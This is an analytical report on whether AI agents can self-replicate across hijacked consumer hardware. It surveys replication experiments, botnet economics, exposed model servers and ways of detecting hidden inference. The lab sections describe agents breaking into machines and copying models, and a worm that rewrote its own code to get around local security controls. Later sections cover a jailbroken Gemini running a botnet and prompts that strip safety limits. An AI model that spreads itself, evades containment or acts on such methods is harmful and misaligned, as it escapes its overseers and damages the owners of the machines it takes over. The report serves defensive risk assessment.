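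The researchers had left an interface on each device open, with no login, so the agent hardly had to break in. The agent's model, GLM-5.2, ran on a separate server throughout. It has 744 billion weights, far too many for the imitated devices, and it installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each of them. The experiment gave no evidence that Llama could have continued the spread alone. At 4 bits per weight, GLM-5.2 would take about 372 GB, which would require some 430 television boxes at the same load per box as in the Gemma test.

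No other open-weight model completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it. The smaller models could ask a larger one for help, but Tom's Hardware reports that they couldn't make meaningful use of that option. This result counts against the compromise of having a small model do the routine work and consult a large one only when it gets stuck.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, had earlier published a test that required more of the agent. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the agent had to find and exploit a flaw in a web application, obtain credentials, and start a working copy of a model on the machine it had entered. The copy included the agent's program and instructions, so a successful copy could attack another target.

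| Model in charge | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6–19%, depending on the test |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% |

The rise from 6% to 81% between two Claude models took less than a year. It is weak evidence about whether Claude could escape, though, because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights and Opus 4.6 was copying Qwen's. The last row is more relevant to consumer hardware. Qwen3.6-27B did as well as GPT-5.4 while running on a single A100, and a model of that size fits on a 24 GB gaming card when compressed to 4 bits per weight. The compressed version may do worse than Palisade's figure, since compressed models can lose much of their ability on long tasks.

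A 33% success rate is less of an obstacle if the agent can retry, because five independent attempts would succeed at least once 87% of the time. However, attempts against the same machine are probably not independent, and each one gives somebody another chance to notice.

According to the website Live in the Future, each of Palisade's targets ran a vulnerable web application that a competent administrator would have patched, and had a graphics processor able to run the model. The researchers told the agents to replicate, and the program automatically approved the agents' commands.

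The earliest of these studies, from Fudan University in China, set a still easier task. Researchers told Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to copy themselves, and SoylentNews reports that Llama produced a separate, working copy in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine. The models only had to copy themselves to another place in the file system, without breaking into another machine. The Fudan team said this crossed a "red line". It showed that two open models could carry out a series of ordinary administrative commands, which would be unsurprising today.

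### A worm that used the machines it captured

The most complete demonstration is the worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). Whenever the worm took over a machine with a suitable graphics processor, it installed its own open-weight model there. Weaker machines, including simulated household devices, sent their queries to one of these stronger machines, and if it became overloaded or disappeared, the queries went to another.

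The researchers ran the worm fifteen times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. Nobody intervened during a run. The averages were:

- 31.3 weaknesses correctly identified
- 23.1 machines on which the worm gained administrator access
- 20.4 machines on which it started a copy of itself
- 5.1 generations of copies, with a maximum of 7

The paper reports that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but the 23.1 machines it exploited are 70% of the 33 in the network. The 73.8% appears to be the worm's success rate once it had identified a weakness, since 23.1 is 73.8% of the 31.3 weaknesses found. The paper's other percentage, the 61.8% of machines that had a working copy of the worm, is correct.

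Growth was slow for a worm. Starting from one agent, it made 20.4 new copies in a week, which is about four and a half doublings, or one every 38 hours. The network had only 33 machines, so the worm may have spread faster at first and then run short of easy targets.

The worm used an unmodified 2025 model that fits on a single data-center card with 80 GB of memory. Earlier studies had found models of this kind too weak for such work. Guan and colleagues argue that these models fall short mainly because they lack specialist knowledge, which a well-designed agent program can supply. Their program broke the attack into phases, recorded failed attempts, provided ready-made tools for error-prone tasks, and looked up relevant information when the model needed it. People had therefore written much of the worm's competence into the program in advance. In some runs, however, the worm went beyond its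 design and rewrote parts of its own code to get around local security controls, which is why the researchers enforced containment from outside the virtual machines.

The worm also read published advisories and used them to exploit three flaws that became public in 2026, after the model's training had ended. Ordinary worms can't do this because each one carries a fixed set of attacks, and it stops spreading once people patch the flaws those attacks exploit.

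The test conditions favored the worm in several ways. The researchers gave every machine at least one exploitable weakness and installed no active defenses. The first processors the worm used were outside the target network and stood in for machines it had supposedly captured earlier. An 80 GB card also has far more memory than the graphics card in any gaming PC. Few household networks contain anything like it, so among consumer devices a gaming PC running a smaller model would have to serve as the stronger machine.

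The table compares the experiments in which a model made copies.

| Experiment | Model in charge | Where it ran | What it copied | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan University | Qwen2.5-72B | The researchers' computer | Itself | 9 of 10 trials |
| Palisade, open model | Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 | Qwen weights | 33% of attempts |
| Palisade, closed model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Its provider's servers | Qwen weights | 81% of attempts |
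| Guan and colleagues | An open model from 2025 | Captured machines, after a start on supplied ones | Itself and its agent program | 20.4 of 33 machines on average |
| Anthropic | GLM-5.2 | A separate server | Llama 3.1 8B | All 8 machines in 4 of 5 trials |

### A fleet the size of Kimwolf

Zhou and Freeman also estimated how much computing power a very large number of hijacked television boxes would provide. They took the size of the Kimwolf botnet, about two million devices, and assumed that every fifteen boxes would run one copy of Gemma:

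2,000,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 133,000 copies

133,000 × 0.39 ≈ 52,000 tokens a second

They estimate that the fleet matches no more than about 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-center chips. That implies around 1,300 tokens a second for each H100, which a chip can reach only by serving many requests at once. If better software doubled the output of an H100, the same fleet would match only about 20.

Forty H100s fit in five ordinary AI servers, so the estimate is a strong argument against using television boxes for computing power. Even this estimate is generous, because it uses the speed measured on a local network, and hardly any household has fifteen such boxes. With 50 ms per hop between homes, the fleet would match about 31 H100s, and with 150 ms, as with relays, about 21. The estimate also assumes that every box is always on. If each were available 90% of the time, a fixed group of fifteen would be complete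 only 21% of the time.

The fleet also could not do everything that 40 H100s can. It could finish about 45,000 yardstick jobs a day, each 100,000 tokens long, but each one would take three days. With 133,000 copies, a single urgent problem would be solved no faster than with one, unless the copies could divide it among themselves.

However, Zhou and Freeman point out that a real replicator could do better by using stronger hardware where it found any, matching different models to different devices, and leaving many machines without a model. A gaming PC generating 20 to 45 tokens a second produces as much text as 50 to 115 groups of fifteen boxes, so a thousand such PCs would match about 750,000 to 1.7 million boxes.

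Computing power is also a poor measure of the harm a botnet can do. In 2016, Mirai, a botnet of routers and cameras, overwhelmed a major internet company and made Amazon, PayPal and Twitter unreachable for many users, according to Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* It used only traffic, sent from devices that couldn't have run a language model. But the estimate is relevant to a warning that Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI might take over the whole internet through a lasting botnet, and that this could happen within a year. If so, the AI would have to do most of its computing on hardware more powerful than television boxes.

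### Copies made and copies lost

A population of copies grows only if the average copy makes more than one other before it is lost. If losses are equally likely at any time,

new copies per copy = average lifetime ÷ time needed to make a copy

Hajime's infections lasted a median of 5.6 hours in one sample, or about 8 hours on average if the risk of loss is constant. If each set-up took 28 hours, Anthropic's fastest estimate, each copy would make only 0.3 new ones on average, and the population would die out. The fifteen boxes running Gemma would fare worse, because losing any box interrupts the whole group. For such a group to last 71 hours on average without replacements, each box would have to stay available for an average of about 44 days.

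Tom's Hardware makes a similar objection: at 28 hours per device, two million devices would take more than 6,000 years of an agent's time. This objection is weaker than it sounds because the copies would work in parallel. If no copies were lost, going from one copy of Gemma to 133,000 would take 17 doublings, or seven to fifteen weeks at 71 to 150 hours per doubling. If the model had to work out all fifteen boxes in each new group from scratch, the seven weeks would become two years.

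That last assumption is unlikely, though, because many of these boxes are nearly identical, so a solution for one should work on others. Tom's Hardware describes a hybrid in which conventional code handles routine operations and the model handles only unexpected events. A hybrid could spread much faster than a pure AI replicator, but most of its speed would come from the conventional code.

Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days. They argue that such a replicator would be hard to shut down despite being slow. By the formula above, it would also have to survive for days on each device, but their experiments didn't test survival.

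### The forecast for the end of 2026

Anthropic's warning that small models may be "months away" from spreading like this is an extrapolation. Zhou and Freeman estimated when a model of about 30 billion weights would match the general ability of GLM-5.2, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, one would match it at the end of 2026. They call this a rough estimate, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

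There are good reasons to think small models will reach the required score around then. By August 2026, Qwen3.8-27B had nearly caught up with far larger open models on Artificial Analysis's index. But models with the same general score can differ a lot on long tasks with many steps, such as replication. The forecast would be more convincing if it extrapolated results from the replication test itself, but only one open model had completed that test, so there was no trend to extrapolate.

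Palisade's results suggest that the threshold depends heavily on the test. In Palisade's tests in May, Qwen3.6-27B, which has fewer than 30 billion weights, produced working copies in a third of attempts. Months later, Anthropic reported that models of this size couldn't complete the full sequence. Palisade counted a single copy on a machine with a strong graphics processor as a success, while Anthropic's sequence covered eight machines and imitated a much weaker kind of device. Guan and colleagues' worm also shows that a better agent program can make up for a weaker model, so somebody could cross the threshold without waiting for a new model.

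Chris Canal, who heads the AI testing company EquiStamp, told Engadget that he would have expected to start worrying seriously in summer 2027, but that Anthropic may know more than he does. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warned against reading the scenario as a prediction. She told reporters that the likelihood is "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

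Even if the forecast comes true on time, a 30-billion-weight model would be too large for one television box. Such a model would make gaming PCs and small servers more dangerous well before it made ovens dangerous.

### The critics' case

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that Anthropic's experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that the researchers had engineered the setup to succeed. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, pointed out that the network was simulated, the ports were unprotected and the server was separate. Townhall, a conservative news site, added that the alarming picture comes from combining two unconnected experiments, one that ran a model on real boxes and another in which an agent spread through simulated ones.

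The facts are right, and Zhou and Freeman report most of them, calling their result an upper bound on real-world success. Kurtzer is also right that this wasn't self-replication in the strict sense, since GLM-5.2 installed a different model. His point about agency is weaker, because the agent worked out its own steps, although the researchers gave it the goal. Palisade and Fudan also told their models to copy themselves. Their studies are therefore evidence of what models can do when instructed, but hardly any evidence that they would do it unprompted, a difference that doesn't matter when a criminal gives the instruction.

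The critics' objection to the planted weaknesses weakens the reported success rates more than it weakens the scenario. Centrum.cz notes that some cheap television boxes leave the factory with the same kind of opening that Anthropic left in its imitated devices, and Kimwolf spread largely on such hardware. Standard versions of Android have several layers of protection. Guan and colleagues say that the weaknesses they planted are common in company networks, but concede that they packed them together at an artificial density. A real network mixes a few vulnerable machines with many secure ones, and some machines raise alarms. They say they tested the worm's reasoning, not its ability to find scarce targets or avoid monitoring, and deliberately gave it no means of hiding. Their success rates therefore aren't estimates for a real network.

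Tom's Hardware argues that network traffic would make the activity very easy to detect, because it involves sending files of several gigabytes and keeping a split model's machines in contact. Sending the weights would certainly be conspicuous, since Gemma's 13 GB has to reach every group of fifteen boxes, whether from another infected device or, as Zhou and Freeman suggest, from a public download site. Writing text creates much less traffic. Even if each message were as large as the 70-billion-weight model's 16 KB, a box would send about 6 KB a second. Reading long inputs creates more. At that message size, each box sends 9 GB during an average coding session, so an agent that reads little would be much less visible than one that reads a lot.

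Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who co-wrote a well-known study of Mirai, doubts that the threat is very new. He told Engadget that Mirai already ran on several kinds of processor, though people had to adapt it to each one. AI could automate that work, but he doesn't think Anthropic demonstrated this "in a compelling way". He also considers "self-replicating" a misnomer for a model split over many devices. He expects a real AI botnet to put a small program on most machines and have it take instructions from elsewhere in the network. That design is close to what Guan and colleagues built, and it would avoid most of the work of moving weights around.

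Bailey concludes that AI will change the economics between attackers and defenders without making new kinds of attack possible. Guan and colleagues agree about the economics. A worm that runs its AI on stolen processors costs its operator nothing extra for each new victim, and it can tailor its attack to every machine, which used to require expensive experts. But their result with the three new flaws partly counters the claim that nothing else changes. If a worm can use a flaw within days of its publication, owners have less time to install the fix. Other researchers can't easily verify this yet, because the team withheld parts of the method and published before peer review was complete.

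AI companies and security experts don't split neatly over how much alarm is justified. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called Anthropic's report an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was troubled by the prospect of a worm that improvises, even though the tests took place under controlled conditions. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the report as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds. Both sides have commercial interests, as Anthropic filed for a stock market listing soon after publishing and Shwartz-Ziv works for a competitor.

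There is more agreement about the remedy. Canal says there is no robust way to stop an open-weight model from acting as a worm, because almost any published technique for removing a model's safeguards works. Bailey advises patching devices, isolating them from one another and using good passwords, since even an AI agent will struggle against a properly secured device.

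## Field records: mining botnets and exposed model servers

Criminals have run heavy calculations on hijacked computers for years, mostly to mine cryptocurrency. Unlike the laboratory tests, their botnets had to survive on machines with real owners and defenses. But a mining program is tiny compared with a language model, so even a very large mining botnet may include few machines that could run an agent.

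### The largest mining botnets

Smominru was the biggest mining botnet known in early 2018, according to BleepingComputer's *Smominru Botnet Infected Over 500,000 Windows Machines*. In *Smominru Monero mining botnet making millions for operators*, the security company Proofpoint counted more than 526,000 infected Windows computers and said it believed most of them were servers. It used a sinkhole, in which investigators take over an internet address that infected machines contact for orders and record which machines connect.

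The figures for Smominru's earnings come from its mining pool, which published its payments to each account. Most miners join a pool, which combines the work of many machines and divides the rewards. The operators had mined about 8,900 units of Monero, a cryptocurrency designed for privacy, worth $2.8 to $3.6 million. They were earning about $8,500 a day, or 1.6 cents per machine. Proofpoint watched the botnet from May 2017 into early 2018, so it lasted at least eight months.

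Crackonosh is a better guide to consumer machines because it spread in pirated copies of games such as Grand Theft Auto V and The Sims 4. Avast's *Cryptominer Malware Hidden Inside Online Games Infected Over 222,000 Systems Worldwide* (2021) dates it to at least June 2018, about three years before the antivirus company described it publicly. The 222,000 count is a running total from December 2020, and Avast was still recording about a thousand hits a day in May 2021, according to Gen Digital's technical report, *Crackonosh*. Avast found payment records for only one of the operators' accounts, which had received 9,000 Monero, then worth more than $2 million, or about $9 per infected PC.

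The share of machines with a usable graphics card is unknown for both botnets. A sinkhole records a machine's address but not its hardware. Proofpoint's list of Smominru's files tentatively identifies one as part of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. The share was probably very low, since most servers have no such card.

PCs infected with Crackonosh could update one another directly, so Avast scanned the internet for machines that answered in the malware's protocol. It found about 370, or one for every 600 PCs in its running total of infections. Some of the others were switched off or already clean, but the main reason for the low count is probably that home routers block incoming connections. This hardly affects mining, because the miner contacts the pool itself, but swarm inference across a chain of these PCs would need a relay for almost every hop.

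### Processor mining and graphics-card mining

Both botnets mined Monero because ordinary processors can mine it. Bitcoin mining already required dedicated farms by then, according to Proofpoint. In 2019 Monero's developers adopted a new mining algorithm, RandomX, which favors ordinary processors over graphics cards and specialized chips. It needs about 2 GB of main memory, or 256 MB in a much slower mode.

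People with graphics cards mostly mined Ethereum instead. Its mining software had to keep a table in graphics memory, and by 2022 this table had grown to about 5 GB. In September of that year, Ethereum stopped rewarding calculation and began choosing who adds the next block of transactions from among people who have deposited some of the currency. Many miners moved to smaller coins, which could not support nearly as much mining, so the income from each card collapsed.

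The change removed the most profitable use of graphics cards, the hardware an agent needs. Mining on them may still be worthwhile for a hijacker, who doesn't pay for electricity. But a hijacker with a few thousand gaming PCs gives up less income by running a model on their graphics cards than they would have in 2021, and could keep mining Monero on the processors at the same time.

### Why mining suits weak machines

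A pool sends each miner a short piece of data. The miner adds a number to it, runs the result through a fixed formula, and checks whether the output falls below a target. If not, it tries another number. Each attempt is independent of the others. The miner reports its near misses to the pool, which can check each one with a single calculation and pays the miner in proportion to the number it receives.

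Akamai's *Decentralized Threat* describes attackers who tried to install a 2.6 MB Monero miner on a decoy server, along with a 21 MB program for communicating with other infected machines. Sending the miner over a 20 Mbit/s uplink takes about a second, while sending a model with 8 billion 4-bit weights takes 27 minutes.

The table compares mining with the two main ways of running a model. The middle column uses the seven PCs and the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier example, and the last column uses a model with 8 billion weights.

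| | Mining Monero | One model split across PCs | A whole small model on each PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory on each machine | About 2 GB of main memory | 6 GB of free graphics memory | A graphics card with 8 GB |
| Files to deliver to each machine | A few megabytes | 5 GB | 4 GB |
| Traffic between machines | None, only short messages to the pool | 16 KB per hop for every token read or written | None, unless agents share results |
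| When one machine leaves | The others continue | All output stops until another machine takes over | One agent stops |
| Value of unfinished work | The pool pays for near misses | The text so far, if another machine has saved it | The text so far, if another machine has saved it |
| Checking the work | One quick calculation | Another chain has to prefill the whole text | Another PC has to prefill the text or repeat the task |

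Mining output adds up across machines. If seven PCs are each available 60% of the time, together they do 60% of the mining they could do if they never switched off. A chain that needed all seven at once, with no spares, would be available less than 3% of the time. Smominru shows the same additive pattern on a large scale. After its pool banned the operators' account, they seem to have lost about a third of their machines, and their output recovered to two-thirds of its former level.

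Seven separate agents would come close to the miners' 60%. They would lose some time to unfinished steps and rereading saved text, but none would have to wait for another machine. A slow PC would delay only its own agent, whereas in a chain it delays every token.

The comparison with mining has limits even for separate agents. A server with 4 GB of memory and no graphics card can earn its operator a little Monero, but it can't run a useful agent. Mining attempts are interchangeable, so a thousand slow machines can replace a hundred fast ones, but a thousand weak agents may still fail to solve a problem that is too hard for each of them. A mining pool also pays anyone who sends valid work, while an agent's output is valuable only to someone who has a task for it. Anthropic has suggested that an AI worm could find customers on a freelancing site (TechRadar, *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only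 months away, Anthropic says*), but nobody has shown that this would work.

### An estimate from a botnet of gaming PCs

Suppose somebody held a botnet like Crackonosh in late 2026 and put a model with 8 billion weights on every suitable PC. The amount of text it could write is

tokens a day = PCs infected × share with 8 GB of graphics memory × hours available × 3,600 × tokens a second × share of time spent writing

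Each of these inputs is uncertain, so the estimate uses a low, a middle and a high value.

- **PCs infected at once.** If Avast's thousand daily hits were new infections, and each lasted 91 days like the average stay of a SETI@home computer, about 91,000 PCs would be infected at any time. The low value assumes 30 days. The high value assumes that all 222,000 were infected together.
- **Graphics memory.** At least 75% of the gaming PCs in Steam's November 2026 survey had 8 GB or more, which is the high value. People who pirate games may well have older cards, so the middle value is 50%. The low value of 25% is close to the share in the 2021 survey, when Crackonosh was active.
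- **Hours available.** The PC must be on and its graphics card must be free. The high value of 14 hours matches the 60% availability that Anderson gives for volunteers' desktop computers. The others are guesses.
- **Speed.** With the seven PCs' memory bandwidth, the calculated limit is 50 to 75 tokens a second, but Chen's measurements on a card with the same bandwidth suggest real speeds of roughly 17 to 60.
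- **Time spent writing.** Half of the available time goes to writing in all three cases. The rest goes to prefill, tools and reloading the model.

The estimate also assumes that the model installs correctly on every suitable PC and that owners don't remove it sooner than they would a miner.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCs infected at once | 30,000 | 91,000 | 222,000 |
| Share with at least 8 GB of graphics memory | 25% | 50% | 75% |
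| Hours available per day | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| Tokens a second while writing | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| Tokens a day | 0.8 billion | 20 billion | 250 billion |
| Jobs of 100,000 tokens a day | 8,000 | 200,000 | 2.5 million |

The high result is about 300 times the low one, so the estimate is useful only for orders of magnitude. In the middle case, about 45,000 PCs would produce more than four times as much text as Anthropic's estimate for two million television boxes, though the boxes would be running a larger model.

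Running a more capable model sharply reduces the total. Qwen3.8-27B, compressed to 2.5 or 3 bits per weight, needs a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, which about 19% of surveyed PCs have. If that share is lowered by a third, as in the middle case, about 12,000 of the 91,000 PCs could run the model. At 20 tokens a second, they would generate 3.4 billion tokens a day, enough for 34,000 jobs.

By the same estimate, a PC in the middle case generates 432,000 tokens a day, so it would roughly match Smominru's mining income of 1.6 cents a day by selling its output at about 4 cents per million tokens. The developers in Zhu and colleagues' logs paid an average of about $25 per million for the output of commercial models. Text from an 8-billion-weight model is worth far less, but it could sell for a small fraction of that price and still compete with mining. The more likely obstacles are installing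 the model, finding enough memory and finding buyers.

### Botnets of household devices

The largest botnets of household devices make money from the devices' internet connections and hardly use their processors. Mirai, which spread through routers, cameras and video recorders in 2016, had about 600,000 devices at its peak, according to a study Michael Bailey co-wrote. Its operators used it to flood targets with traffic. Engadget reports that they were trying to disrupt Sony's PlayStation Network when they hit Dyn, an internet company whose failure made many websites unreachable, and that Sony lost an estimated $2.7 million in revenue.

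Kimwolf is more than three times as large. Researchers at XLab, part of the Chinese security company QiAnXin, took over one of the domains its devices contacted and saw 2.7 million addresses over three days in December 2025, with a peak of 1.83 million in one day. XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* explains that address counts can overstate the number of devices, because internet providers regularly give homes new addresses and one box can appear several times. The counts also missed some devices, since the researchers saw only part of the botnet and many boxes were off at any given time. They estimated that Kimwolf had more than 1.8 million devices.

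Another security company, Synthient, put the number above 2 million in January. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that two-thirds of these devices were Android television boxes with no security or authentication built in.

Kimwolf mostly relays other people's traffic, so that the traffic seems to come from an ordinary home. Its operators also make money from paid app installations and flooding attacks, according to SecurityWeek's *Kimwolf Android Botnet Grows Through Residential Proxy Networks*. The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets* (2026) describes a November 2025 attack that reached a record 31.4 terabits a second but lasted only 35 seconds. The internet company Cloudflare attributed it to Kimwolf and its sister botnet Aisuru.

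The number of attack commands is a poor measure of Kimwolf's size. XLab recorded 1.7 billion commands in three days of November, while US court documents attribute just over 25,000 to Kimwolf in all, so the two figures must measure different things. One attack that month, in which XLab confirmed Kimwolf's involvement, came from 450,000 addresses, about a quarter of XLab's estimate of the number of devices in the botnet.

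Google led an operation against a similar botnet, XCPE, in November 2026. The botnet consisted of 1.3 million television boxes, and Google says their manufacturer installed the malware. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that the same malware turned up in karaoke machines, digital signs and devices for remote medical care. The manufacturer also let other criminals install their own software on the boxes for a fee. A buyer could in principle have installed parts of a model this way without breaking into the boxes.

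There is little reason to expect buyers to run AI models on the compromised devices. Anthropic estimates that a fleet the size of Kimwolf has the computing power of at most 40 data-center chips, but its two million home internet addresses can hide a great deal of traffic. An agent whose model runs on stronger hardware would probably use the devices as relays, much as criminals already do.

### Model servers that anyone can use

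Some people run models on their own computers and leave them open to strangers. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but one setting opens it to the internet. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, which scans the internet, searched for exposed Ollama servers over 293 days. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 in 130 countries. A little over 30% were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

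Far fewer servers were available at any one time. The scans found 36% of the servers only once, while about 23,000, or 13% of the total, accounted for 76% of all sightings. A group of 5,000 were both capable and reliable, with an average uptime of 87%, compared with 60% for volunteers' desktop computers, though many of these servers were probably in data centers.

The scans showed which models a server offered but not its hardware. Most of the models were small and compressed. Files with 4-bit weights made up 72% of the total and 16-bit files 19%. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion weights, found on 26% of servers, and smaller sizes were nearly as common. The leading families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, all now old. A gaming PC could run most of these models, but rented servers use the same files, so the models don't show how many servers were consumer machines.

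The servers' networks also don't show clearly how many were consumer devices. By one classification, 56% of the servers were on fixed-line networks, including those of home internet providers. By another, 32% were on telecom or residential networks and 32% belonged to the largest cloud companies. Servers on home networks stored more models on average than the others but were less likely to have one running.

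Nearly half of the servers offered a model that supports tool calls. SentinelOne considers these servers the most dangerous because they might be able to run code or reach private files. That probably overstates the risk, since Ollama's tool-support label describes the model, and the program that sends the request normally runs the tools. An outside agent can still use these servers, because it can bring its own tools and needs only a model that can call them.

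An agent that uses these servers avoids the hardest parts of Anthropic's replication sequence, because the owners have already downloaded the weights and got inference working. But the agent doesn't control the machine, and it loses the model as soon as the owner changes the setting back.

SentinelOne describes how criminals could misuse the servers but records no actual misuse. It found at least 201 servers with standard instructions that remove a model's safety limits, though the owners may prefer to run them that way. The security company Symantec found better evidence of abuse by setting up a decoy that looked like an open model server. In the summer of 2026, an attack program sent the decoy a full set of instructions meant for a real model. The model was to find targets, steal data and install cryptocurrency miners, taking up to 100,000 steps without human approval, according to Help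 Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026).

The decoy logged more than 127,000 requests. Most came from people looking for model servers or trying stolen access keys, so there is demand for other people's models. But the decoy never carried out the agent's instructions, and there is no evidence of how well they would have worked. The agent's request described about 74 tools, which would be a lot for the small models that most exposed servers offer.

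Other intruders have taken over AI servers and ignored the models. Malware called PoeLLM has infected more than 3,400 servers since April 2026, most of them apparently running AI software such as Ollama or LiteLLM. It uses them to mine cryptocurrency and find more victims (Help Net Security, *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers*, 2026). The miner that Akamai examined also arrived through a decoy Ollama server. These intruders had, or thought they had, a working model, but probably chose mining because a mining pool pays immediately, while an agent has to find something profitable to do.

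### Agents in real attacks

As of December 2026, no public report appears to document an agent running its own model on hijacked consumer machines. Anthropic's researchers wrote in October that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator", according to NDTV. When Clark wrote in *Import AI 467* that self-replicating AI viruses "are here", he was describing a university prototype.

In the attacks on record, the model ran outside the infected computers. Akamai's *What We Do in the Shadow (AI)* describes LameHug, malware used in real attacks, which got commands from a model on the AI hosting site Hugging Face and ran them on the infected computer. In March and April 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal used Google's Gemini to run a botnet of eight PCs in a dental clinic. Gemini wrote 89% of the text in the logs and moved the botnet to a new control server in six minutes, but the hijacked PCs only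 ran its commands, according to Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026).

Both operations depended on a company that could cut off the model, but the arrangement left them with almost no data to move. The instructions for the dental-clinic botnet were three text files totaling about 5 KB, roughly a millionth of the size of an 8-billion-weight model.

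The attacker Symantec described came closest to running an agent on other people's hardware. Some exposed Ollama servers are in homes, so the agent could have used a model on a stranger's PC without the owner's consent. But the only server known to have received the agent's instructions was the decoy, and any model on a home PC would have been one the owner had installed.

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that none exists. Crackonosh spread for about three years before Avast described it, and most early reports on Smominru covered only a fraction of the botnet. A few dozen gaming PCs running a model could easily escape public notice, but hundreds of thousands would be much harder to miss because each would first have to receive several gigabytes of weights.

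## Detection records: how hidden inference shows itself

An 8-billion-parameter model with a 15,000-token context uses about 6 GB of graphics memory. That is most of the memory on an 8 GB card, and it is visible in Windows Task Manager. Most people don't look, and many who do wouldn't know what figure to expect. Hidden inference leaves plenty of traces, so discovery depends mainly on who is watching the device.

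### Signs an owner can see

| Sign | Size | Ordinary causes |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics memory in use | 6 GB for 8 billion weights, 10 to 14 GB for Qwen3.8-27B before its text | Games, video editing |
| Graphics processor load | High while the model writes, low while its tools run | Games, 3D programs |
| Power, heat and fan noise | Perhaps 200 W above idle on a mid-range gaming card | Games, dust, hot weather |
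| Slow games | Stutter when the game and the model together need more memory than the card has | New games, faulty drivers |
| New files | 4 GB for 8 billion weights, 14 GB for Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits | Game downloads, often far larger |
| Network traffic | Several gigabytes when the model arrives, and much less afterwards unless machines share a model | Video, backups, game updates |

Load readings are easy to misread. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains that "GPU utilization" normally means the share of time in which the card is running anything. A card generating text can therefore show a load near 100% while most of its arithmetic units wait for memory.

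Power draw can distinguish loads that show the same utilization. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) compared several loads on an L40S, a data-center card. Training and an attack program limited by memory speed both showed 100% utilization, but training drew 349 W and the attack program drew 237 W. Memory speed also limits decode, so a hidden model may well run cooler and quieter than a demanding game.

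Heat and fan noise are weaker signs because, as Tanana (2024) points out in *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking*, they also depend on the room temperature, the card and its thermal paste. He also notes that some hidden miners go idle when the user opens Task Manager. A fan that quietens every time Task Manager opens is a warning sign.

### The electricity bill

Inference on a gaming card adds

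extra electricity in kWh = extra watts × hours ÷ 1,000

If hidden inference runs 8 hours a day and makes a graphics card draw 200 W more than when idle, it adds 1.6 kWh a day, or 48 kWh in a 30-day month. At 17 cents per kWh, roughly the price for American households, that costs about $8. A laptop card drawing an extra 60 W would add about $2.50 a month, and a top-end desktop card drawing an extra 400 W would add about $16. These wattages are assumptions, and the real figures depend on the card and the model.

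An American home uses around 900 kWh a month, so 48 kWh is about 5% of the bill. Hot or cold weather can hide an increase that small. The increase is larger if the agent keeps awake a PC that would otherwise sleep, because the rest of the PC draws power too. A television box that drew an extra 5 W around the clock would add only about 60 cents a month.

A smart plug shows a change in power use much sooner than an electricity bill does. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used one in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* to check the power readings of a desktop PC with an RTX 5080. Malware on the PC can interfere with readings taken there, but it can't easily change what a separate plug measures.

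### How security software finds hidden miners

Most published detection rates for hidden work on graphics cards come from cryptocurrency mining. Antivirus programs recognize known miners by their files. Behavioral detection looks at what a program does, so it can also catch miners nobody has seen before.

Tanana's detector monitors the load and memory of each program that uses the graphics card. On a PC with a 12 GB Nvidia card, he found that miners used at least 85% of the processor's time and 96% of the graphics memory. Their load hardly varied, with a deviation below 3.1 points. The legitimate programs used less than 79% of the memory on average, and all except a graphics stress test had a deviation of at least 4.7 points.

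In a further test, the detector caught eight of ten miner configurations and wrongly flagged one of five legitimate programs, a benchmark. The two configurations it missed had a less steady load than the others. With only ten configurations, the true detection rate could be from about 44% to 97%. Tanana also used ordinary mining software instead of live malware.

Processor telemetry works at a lower level, using the counters that modern processors keep for events such as instructions and memory accesses. Mining leaves a recognizable pattern in these counters because it repeats one formula endlessly. Since 2021, Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint, a security program for companies, has used the counters in Intel processors to find miners. *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025) notes that reading such counters requires administrator rights. A company's security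 software already has these rights.

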